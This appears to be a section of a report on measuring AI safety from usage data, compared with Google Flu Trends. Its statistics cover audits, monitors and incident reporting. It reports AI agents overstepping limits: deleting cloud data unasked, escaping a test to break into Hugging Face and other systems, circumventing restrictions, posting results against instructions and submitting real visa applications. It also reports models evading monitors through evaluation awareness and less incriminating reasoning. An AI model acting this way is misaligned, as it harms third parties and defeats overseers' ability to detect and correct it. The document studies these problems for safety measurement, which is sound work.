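OpenAI used this method to predict how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave as a coding agent for its own employees. In the simulation, severe misbehaviour was more common than with GPT-5.5. Severe misbehaviour here means actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Monitoring of real internal use found an increase of similar size. This supports the method, but unlike the GPT-5.4 forecast, this one was not blind, because some of the replayed conversations came from employees already using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

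OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published in September 2026, forecast a change in the opposite direction. On 54,218 internal coding tasks, the monitor flagged severe misbehaviour 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 times for GPT-6 Astra, a fall of 53%. The difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

Astra's lower rate of severe flags may not all be due to better behaviour, however. Its reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, so the advantage that replays had with GPT-5.2 was weaker here. When OpenAI left out tasks in which either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. This check is useful, but it can only exclude awareness that a model puts into words. OpenAI puts more weight on the judge model, which mistook the simulated transcript for the real one 42.6%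 of the time.

METR, which evaluates AI models, had anticipated this problem in its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). It wrote that it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection. Apollo Research tested Astra for deception and sabotage, and found that the model showed awareness of being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its short evaluation were not substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned.

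The monitor in OpenAI's simulation also relied on the chain of thought, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to write down incriminating reasoning. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's severe actions but only 40% of Astra's, it would flag half as many for Astra even if both models took such actions equally often. OpenAI's tests suggest that a monitor could recognise many highly destructive actions without seeing the reasoning, so the difference in written reasoning is less likely to explain a fall in flags for the most destructive actions than for subtler ones.

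## Where does the comparison with flu tracking break down?

OpenAI could replay old conversations with a new model because it had kept them. An AI developer who doubts a figure can also ask experts to read the conversations, change the definition behind the figure and label them all again. Google could not have done anything similar with Flu Trends, which used only counts of searches, because nobody could go back to a search from January 2013 and find out whether the person typing was ill.

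This advantage is smallest for behaviour counts, such as thumbs-ups, return visits and interruptions of a coding agent, so these counts are the most like flu searches. A click, like a search, can have many causes, and the total doesn't show which has changed. Moving a thumbs-up button could change the count overnight, much as a new search suggestion could change the number of flu searches.

The comparison with flu tracking is weaker for automatic flags. The software flags conversations based on their content, so reviewers can read the flagged conversations and count the false alarms, but they can't count the cases the software missed this way.

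Of the ways to measure safety from usage data, grading a random sample of conversations is the least like Flu Trends. Google chose search queries that had risen and fallen with flu in the past, but random sampling doesn't depend on any such correlation. If a model lies about a tool's result, the lie is usually in the record, so the grader can judge it directly. This is closer to testing a random sample of people for influenza than to counting searches. The grader will make mistakes, but experts can estimate how many by reading the same conversations. The comparison with Flu Trends is stronger when the developer wants to know whether users came to harm, because the record then contains only indirect signs of it.

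### No weekly count of AI harm

People could detect Google's error because the CDC published its own figure every Friday. Nobody publishes a weekly count of the harm AI does. The closest substitutes are incident databases, which rely heavily on news reports. When the number of entries rises, AI may have become more dangerous, more people may be using it, or journalists may be paying more attention.

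*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared one of these databases, the AI Incident Database, with California's official collision reports for self-driving cars. California requires companies that test these cars to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the database added at most 4 incidents a month involving self-driving cars, while the state received up to 22 collision reports a month. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.123, and shifting one series by up to six months did not produce a significant match. Some mismatch was inevitable because the database apparently also covered Teslas and a few incidents outside California. Even so, anyone following the news reports would have learned very little about when collisions rose or fell.

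Most AI products lack even this much official data. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues found no regulator that counts incidents per unit of use. To estimate how widely people used the software, they had to rely on how many users of the code-sharing site GitHub had starred it.

New reporting laws won't fill this gap soon. Under the California law reproduced by CounselStack, developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", and the reports are exempt from public-records requests. From 2027 the state will produce an anonymised annual summary, but Johnson (2025) points out that the public won't learn which models were involved.

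The legal definition is also narrow. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California officials said that this did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that no such breakout has clearly met it so far, and that laws taking effect in New York and Illinois in 2027 use essentially the same definition. The yearly summary could therefore list no incidents after a year with several break-ins. The US government is still designing its own process, which a White House task force assigned to a defence official in October, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

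### Harm and intentions that the log doesn't show

Many people who searched for flu were ill or looking after someone who was, but the victim of AI misuse is often a stranger who has never used the product. When someone loses money to a scam written by a chatbot, the loss doesn't appear in the chatbot's records. The *2026 International AI Safety Report*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, finds that such crimes are well documented but that systematic data on their frequency and severity is limited.

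Incident reports don't fill the gaps in usage data, because they work best for sudden, visible harm. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that dependency and subtle persuasion rarely produce a single event to report. Such harms can be missing from both the usage data and the incident count.

People with flu also had no reason to disguise their searches, whereas people who want harmful help from an AI system can reword a request or break it into smaller steps. The *2026 International AI Safety Report* notes that this still sometimes works. Splitting a request is a particular problem for graded samples. If someone spreads a harmful project over ten conversations, a grader that reads one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them, and the estimated rate of misuse will be too low.

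The models may hide things too, for instance by behaving better when they recognise a test, a problem that didn't arise in flu surveillance. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to minimise the problem.

### Who benefits from a low figure

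Google wanted accurate flu estimates and gained nothing from low ones. An AI company, by contrast, may find it easier to attract customers and avoid regulation if it reports little harm, though it may prefer a high figure for banned accounts, which can look like vigilance. The company also usually defines the harm, chooses the grader, selects the conversations and decides whether to publish the result.

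Companies have been slow to disclose some incidents, which gives some reason for concern. Google waited nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. Fischer and Presta report that after one of OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government website for Medicare statistics, the company waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. A company may reasonably delay disclosure to get its facts right, but a company that doesn't want to publish bad news can always give the same reason.

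AI companies have sometimes been open about incidents. OpenAI published a report on the Hugging Face break-in and let outsiders investigate, although GovAI says the limited scope of such voluntary investigations left important questions unanswered. Anthropic published a report on its own models' breakouts. Stricter reporting laws could make companies less open, since Matias and Zhang think New York's law gives some of them a reason to avoid reporting.

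Preregistration is a partial remedy. It kept Williams and colleagues from quietly adjusting their GPT-5.4 forecasts. They also disclosed two mistakes in their comparison figures that had favoured their own method, which is good evidence of their honesty. But a company that preregisters its forecasts can still use a lenient grader, leave an awkward category off the list or choose not to publish the next study.

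### What zero cases can prove

Flu returns every winter, so Google never had to estimate the rate of something it had not yet seen. AI developers do have to, because the failures they fear most may be extremely rare. Suppose that a certain failure occurs in a share p of conversations. The chance of finding no cases in n independent conversations is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the rate p at which the chance of finding no cases in a sample of n falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. Any higher rate would probably have produced at least one case.

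| Conversations without a case | Upper bound per million | Cases this would allow in a billion conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 15 | 15,000 |
| 700,000 | 4.3 | 4,300 |
| 1.3 million | 2.3 | 2,300 |
| 30 million | 0.1 | 100 |

The deployment-simulation study used 1.3 million conversations from four models. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of the others, so the bound for any one model is weaker than a bound based on all 1.3 million. The formula also assumes that the grader never misses a case. If it misses half of them, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n. Conversations are also not fully independent, so twenty similar ones from the same person provide less evidence than twenty from different people.

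Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A sample of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing even one case, while a billion conversations would contain about 100.

Kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has thought of are harder to rule out, because someone has to notice them first. The team assumed that its audit would reveal any new kind that appeared at least ten times among the 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, so it could rule out only new kinds that occur in more than about 29 per million conversations. A kind that common would appear about 20 times on average, and would have only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times.

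Repeating the same question can reveal some rare failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five open models. Llama-3.1-8B, one of Meta's smaller models, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely next word. When it generated 10,000 varied answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests.

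Generating 10,000 answers per request takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also used a shortcut called importance sampling. They altered the model to give harmful answers more often, then corrected for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a case. This matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But someone still has to choose the requests, and they found that even harmless rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

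In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead extrapolate from a small test. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce a bad response, and find that the highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries. This let them forecast failures for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. Extrapolation makes a small test more informative, as long as the later queries are of the same kind as those tested.

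A new capability can make both that condition and the 3/n rule fail. A chatbot that can't act on other computers will never break into one, however many conversations a developer checks. The developer can learn almost nothing from its perfect record about a successor that can work alone for days, because the old conversations never gave the chatbot an opportunity to break in. Williams and colleagues warn that oversampling risky conversations doesn't solve this either if none of them would lead the new model to use its new abilities.

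### Conversations that the studies leave out

The main deployment-simulation study also covered only part of OpenAI's traffic. It left out:

- business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, and software that reaches the models through OpenAI's programming interface (API);
- Codex, the company's coding agent, which the team studied separately and only among employees;
- Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models;
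- OpenAI's own employees.

These exclusions could bias the results in either direction. Someone planning a crime might use a Temporary Chat or refuse to share data, which would make the published misuse rates too low. Business users may ask for less disallowed content but give the model longer tasks and more tools, so leaving them out could overstate the rate of hate speech and understate how often the model falsely claims to have finished its work. Suppose some kind of deception occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies in the traffic studied and 50 of every 100,000 in the excluded traffic, which makes up 40% of all replies. The true rate would then be 26 per 100,000, more than two and a half times the published rate. The study doesn't report how large the excluded share is, so outsiders can't make this correction.

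A complete record of customer conversations would also leave out failures that happen during testing. Hoefer recounts one such failure from 2026, when Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August.

Developers have no usage data for models that people download and run on their own computers. The *2026 International AI Safety Report* adds that these models' safeguards are easier to remove and that nobody can recall the models after release. Because of this gap, a monitored service's data can also overstate how much the service has reduced misuse overall. If a company improves its detection and half of its misusers switch to downloaded models, its misuse rate falls by about half, but total misuse may not change.

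### The case for learning from deployment

OpenAI accepts that usage data has gaps but argues that developers can't do without it. Under its approach, which it calls iterative deployment, it releases a system step by step, watches what happens and uses the lessons for the next one. It reasons that AI improves fairly continuously, so the current system is the best guide to its successor. If so, withholding a model would also leave developers with less information about how to make the next one safe.

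OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), for example, describes a model that could work alone for very long periods, which the company made available to some staff. Earlier models had stopped when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it, and OpenAI's existing tests had not captured the behaviour. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one alone. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

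OpenAI then restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. It doesn't say how many sessions this covers, so readers have no n to put into the formula. Still, real use revealed a problem that the tests had missed, and the company found it while few people had access.

The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, agrees that iterative deployment is useful at present but doubts that progress will stay continuous. Some new models may differ so much from earlier ones that the old precautions stop working just as failures become more dangerous. A developer that waits for harm before reacting would then be too late. Thezvi thinks iterative deployment is great only if the developer also uses it to decide when to stop, and that developers can be bolder with closed releases, which are easier to undo.

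The two sides also disagree about GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI at first withheld because it feared misuse. OpenAI now cites that decision as an example of more caution than a system's power warranted. Miles Brundage, formerly its head of policy research, replied that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages and that the caution was justified, according to Wccftech's *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company Of Altering Its AI Safety*. Nobody knew in advance that the release would be harmless, so the outcome doesn't show whether the caution was justified.

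The long-running model gives both sides some support. OpenAI stopped when it saw a problem, as the critics ask. But in one incident the model posted its results on a public website against instructions. Although OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, other people had already used the method in it. That did little damage, because the method was only a faster way to train a small language model. Researchers who refitted flu models every week also corrected errors only after the models had made them, but health officials could tolerate a few bad estimates. Learning from deployment is much riskier when the first failure might be severe and irreversible.

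## How can usage data be tied to direct measurements of safety?

Google could have corrected Flu Trends with the figures that the CDC published every week. Nobody publishes such figures for AI harm, so an AI developer has to produce its own reference measure. One way is to have experts regularly read a random sample of conversations that is large enough to find out how far off the automatic grader is.

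### Correcting the grader with a random audit

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine a small number of expert labels with a large number of automatic ones. The idea comes from survey sampling. For a rate, it amounts to one subtraction:

estimate = grader's rate on all traffic − (grader's rate in the audit − experts' rate in the audit)

Suppose a grader flags 0.50% of a million conversations. Experts then read another 10,000 conversations, chosen at random from the same traffic, without seeing the grader's labels. The grader flags 52 of these (0.52%), and the experts find 32 real cases (0.32%). The grader's rate in this sample is 0.20 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate for all traffic is 0.50% − 0.20% = 0.30%.

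The formula adjusts the experts' 0.32% because the audit happened to contain a slightly higher share of flagged conversations than the traffic as a whole, and so probably a slightly higher share of real cases too. The experts have to read unflagged conversations as well as flagged ones to find the cases that the grader missed.

The correction for known grader errors described earlier relies on error rates measured in the past, so it fails when those rates drift. An audit measures the current error, so the developer doesn't have to assume anything about how the grader works or whether it has changed. But the audit must use a random sample of the traffic it is meant to describe, which rules out conversations that users chose to share and last year's audit.

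Angelopoulos and colleagues also give a 95% confidence interval:

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of the grader's errors / n + variance of the grader's labels / N)

Here n is the number of audited conversations and N the number that only the grader has read. If the grader flagged all 32 real cases in the example, the margin is ±0.09 points, compared with ±0.11 for the audit alone. If it missed ten of them and raised 30 false alarms, its average error is still 0.20 points, but the margin grows to ±0.12, and the developer would do better to ignore the grader. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) solves this problem by using the data to set how much weight the grader gets. The result is essentially never worse than using the audit alone.

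A good grader reduces the number of expert labels a developer needs, but the developer has to keep collecting them even after the grader has done well in several audits. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) has a relevant theorem, although it concerns ranking AI models by human preference. If the chance of asking people about a given pair of models shrinks towards zero, the estimate for that pair can't keep improving at the usual rate, even with a fixed AI judge.

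Choosing which labels to check can save some of that work. In a test described in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026), the new method needed 616 human labels to estimate the share of misinformation among news headlines with an interval ten percentage points wide. The best alternative needed 742. But 55% of those headlines were misinformation, so the test doesn't show how much the method would save when harm is rare.

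### Finding rare cases

If a problem occurs in one of every 10,000 conversations, an audit of 10,000 conversations finds one case on average. It has a 37% chance of finding none and a 26% chance of finding two or more, so the estimate depends mostly on luck. Social media companies have the same difficulty, and Meta's *Prevalence metric* gives only an upper limit for violations that people very rarely see.

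Weighted sampling makes better use of the experts' time. The developer gives each conversation a risk score, audits high-scoring conversations more often, and then counts each one for less. Suppose a million conversations contain 100 real cases, and the 1% with the highest scores contain 80 of them:

| Risk score | Conversations | Real cases | Audited | Cases found, on average | Each case counts as |
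|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10,000 | 80 | 5,000 | 40 | 2 |
| Low | 990,000 | 20 | 5,000 | 0.1 | 198 |

The experts now find about 40 cases instead of one, and the estimate is still right on average (40 × 2 + 0.1 × 198 ≈ 100). Even with 40 times as many cases, the standard error falls only from about 100 cases per million to about 64, because in roughly one audit in ten the experts find a low-scoring case, which adds 198 to the estimate. If the high-scoring group contained 95 of the 100 cases, the standard error would be about 33.

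YouTube was already using a method of this kind to estimate how many of its videos broke its rules when Liu (2019), in *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, described it. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a newer system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. It estimates what share of views go to posts that break a given rule. The chance of sampling a post is proportional to

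number of views × (risk score + a small constant)

The constant gives even posts with very low scores some chance of selection. For the same number of labels, the samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone.

Dobi and colleagues also simulated a risk score that gets worse at picking out violations. The estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, but the confidence intervals became up to 63% wider. An outdated risk score therefore only makes the estimate less precise, whereas Flu Trends gave wrong estimates when the link between searches and flu changed. Relying too heavily on the score also widens the intervals. When the team raised it to the fourth power, the intervals were 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few posts with very large weights dominated the result.

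### Changing the grader without breaking the series

Running the old and new graders on the same conversations shows how much of a change in the flag rate comes from the grader. Suppose the old grader flagged 0.50% of conversations in June and the new one flags 0.80% in July. If the old grader flags 0.52% of the July conversations, then 0.28 percentage points of the increase come from the new grader and 0.02 from changes in the conversations.

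An audit gives a second check when the grader changes. Once the old and new graders' rates are corrected with the same expert labels, they should agree within the margin of error, because both estimate what the experts would have found. The published series can therefore continue through the change, as long as the experts keep using the same definition. If the definition changes, the experts have to relabel some old conversations.

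Pinterest follows much of this procedure. It stores the version of the model, prompt and policy with each label, and relabels old samples after a policy change. When it updates the risk score used for sampling, it runs the old and new scores side by side and checks that the estimates agree. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes the "golden set" of labelled examples that Pinterest's experts maintain for testing graders.

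A grader can also change without the developer knowing if another company supplies the model and updates it. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of human-labeled items and regularly rescoring some of them with the current grader. Because the items never change, any change in the gap between the grader's scores and the human labels must come from the grader. If scores fall on new traffic but not on the fixed items, the product has probably become worse.

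Li tested the method on graders that scored the quality of AI responses. It identified an unannounced switch from one Gemini model to another in all 60 runs. When Li made the grader's instructions stricter, the method correctly identified the grader as the cause in 110 of 120 runs.

A common alternative is to run an ordinary significance test every time a new score arrives. On streams where nothing had changed, this raised a false alarm 75% of the time. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of getting at least one grows with every test. Even 20 independent tests would produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time. Li's method avoids this by using a statistic that stays valid however often someone checks it.

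The fixed items can't replace random audits. If users start using new slang that the grader misinterprets, its error rate rises even though the grader hasn't changed and still scores the fixed items correctly.

### Recording product changes and retiring a proxy

Google published no measurement of how its search suggestions affected flu searches. An AI developer can avoid such a gap by logging every change that might affect its usage data, such as a new system prompt, a moved feedback button, a price cut that attracts new users, or an update to the detection software. For each change, the developer should record the date, the share of users affected and the expected effect on each proxy. For large changes, the developer can leave a small random group of users on the old version for a few weeks and measure the effect directly.

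The developer should also decide in advance when to stop using a proxy, because a company can always find a reason to keep a flattering figure. Pinterest has something close to such a rule. Before it launches a measure, the AI grader's estimates must agree with majority votes of three human labellers within limits set for each policy, and staff keep checking against these limits after the launch. Before accepting an unusual rise as real, they relabel the same sample and have experts review the posts that most influenced the estimate. Dobi and colleagues don't give the limits or explain when Pinterest would abandon a measure.

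A developer could adopt a rule like this one:

- stop publishing the uncorrected rate if it is more than 50% away from the corrected rate in two audits in a row;
- stop using the proxy to predict future rates if, over a year, it predicts the next audit less accurately than the previous audit did;
- stop treating it as evidence of safety once anyone trains a model to improve it, until a new audit has checked it.

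Choosing the numbers early matters more than their exact values. In the example above, the grader's 0.50% is 67% higher than the corrected 0.30%, so the grader would already have failed once. The second condition would have ruled out Flu Trends after the winter of 2010–11, when it was less accurate than the persistence forecast. A retired proxy can still help select conversations for audits, where its errors do less damage.

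### What a randomised trial can add

Even a perfect audit shows only what happened in the conversations. To find out whether an AI system makes people more capable of causing harm, researchers have to compare people who have access to it with people who don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience.

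The participants worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. The trial's five tasks together resembled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants could largely choose which tasks to attempt and when, but had to grow cells successfully before trying to produce a virus. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from, and the team had registered its main outcome measure in advance.

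That outcome was completing the three core tasks, which four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3%, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. In an analysis they had not planned, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a modest hindrance to a large benefit.

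The trial therefore doesn't show that AI made no difference. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. Its participants were novices using models now more than a year old, so the result may not apply to skilled users or current models.

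A count of biology questions would have given a very different impression. People in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, so 77 people would send about 69,000 prompts in 39 sessions. A developer watching the logs might have concluded that its models were helping dozens of people to make a virus. The logs contain no comparison group, so they couldn't have shown that people without AI finished about as often. People who used AI more were also not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a benefit.

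The conversations still helped explain the result. In them, models gave workable instructions for growing cells but often suggested wrong sequences and materials for another task. A developer could also use a trial to estimate how much AI raises the chance of success, and audited usage data to estimate how many people are seriously trying. The developer would need both estimates, and a new trial for each new generation of models.

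### Access for outside researchers

A company that runs its own audits still chooses the questions and decides what to publish. Anthropic partly addressed this with a pilot that let outsiders study Claude conversations. The Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford and METR each designed their own study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Under the contracts, Anthropic could review the results only for users' privacy, its own confidential information, accuracy, and details that could help people break its rules, and the researchers were free to publish findings that Anthropic disliked.

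The Stanford group found that over half of the conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks, meaning those that affect others or are hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such tasks for themselves. A company might not have thought to ask how often people delegate them.

But the researchers saw only categories and percentages, so they couldn't check Claude's labels against the conversations. METR came closest to a direct check. It had Claude estimate how long programming tasks would take without AI, and compared such estimates with known times from an earlier study of developers. The two were correlated, but the estimates could still have been consistently too high or too low. Anthropic also altered or removed categories that described how users got around its safeguards. These made up less than 5% of each study, and Anthropic told the researchers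 what it had changed, but a safety researcher might have wanted those categories in particular.

### Serious incidents and the EU's rules

Developers can also test their graders against confirmed incidents. If investigators establish that a chatbot contributed to ten serious injuries, the developer can check whether its grader had flagged those conversations. If it flagged only four, the developer has good reason to doubt a claimed detection rate of 90%. The ten incidents can reveal failures that a small audit would miss, but they are not a random sample and can't give a rate of harm.

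The European Union's AI Act requires some reporting of this kind. It defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of the following, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026):

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
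- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The duties depend on whether a company supplies a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, or a "high-risk" system, such as one for biometric identification. As of December 2026, the main dates are:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for suppliers of general-purpose models |
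| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk uses that the Act lists |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover |

The first two dates come from Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Union set the last two in an amendment that took effect in July 2026. The Act's articles on monitoring and incident reports for high-risk systems have formally applied since August 2026. They will probably have little effect until the later dates, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until then. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans.

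The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice, describes one way for companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to comply. Companies that sign the code agree to monitor their models after release and to give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version, its chain of thought if available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They don't have to give this access if the model is at least about as safe as one that has already met certain criteria. A company normally can't delay an evaluator's publication by more than 30 business days.

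Signatories must also track and report serious incidents. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) gives the deadlines: a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved. According to the code, companies may lose or overwrite the relevant information before they learn of an incident, so they need to keep records beforehand.

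These rules improve on voluntary disclosure, but they don't require anyone to measure how often harm occurs. The code lists eleven examples of monitoring methods, including user feedback and privacy-preserving analysis of logs, but none is a random audit by experts. The law firm Latham & Watkins also objects in *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* that the code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents unclear. Two companies with the same number of incidents could therefore report different numbers.

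### Expert time and privacy

If an expert needs three minutes per conversation, auditing 10,000 conversations takes 500 hours. Having two experts read each one, so that the developer can measure how often they disagree, takes 1,000 hours, about half a year's work for one person. Doing this every month would take six full-time experts, and different harms may need different specialists. The experts' labels aren't perfect, as the disagreements among OpenAI's clinicians showed, and a random audit can't correct a mistake that the experts share.

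AI graders can do most of the reading, which spares people from looking at disturbing material all day. Dobi and colleagues report that AI graders cut Pinterest's labelling costs by more than 90% and made labelling about 15 times faster than human review. But Pinterest labels 10,000 to 100,000 posts a day per policy to detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5%. An expert audit of a few thousand conversations could show that a grader is badly wrong, but it would be too small to detect a 5% rise in harm over a month.

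Privacy is the harder objection, because people tell chatbots things they would not post on Pinterest. A weighted audit makes the problem worse, since it selects the conversations most likely to concern suicide, abuse or crime. Companies can remove names, restrict who reads the conversations and delete the copies afterwards, but the content alone may identify someone. If users learn that strangers might read what they write, some will stop confiding in the chatbot. This would change the usage data and might deprive those users of help. A company could audit only the conversations of users who give permission, but people planning crimes are unlikely to agree.
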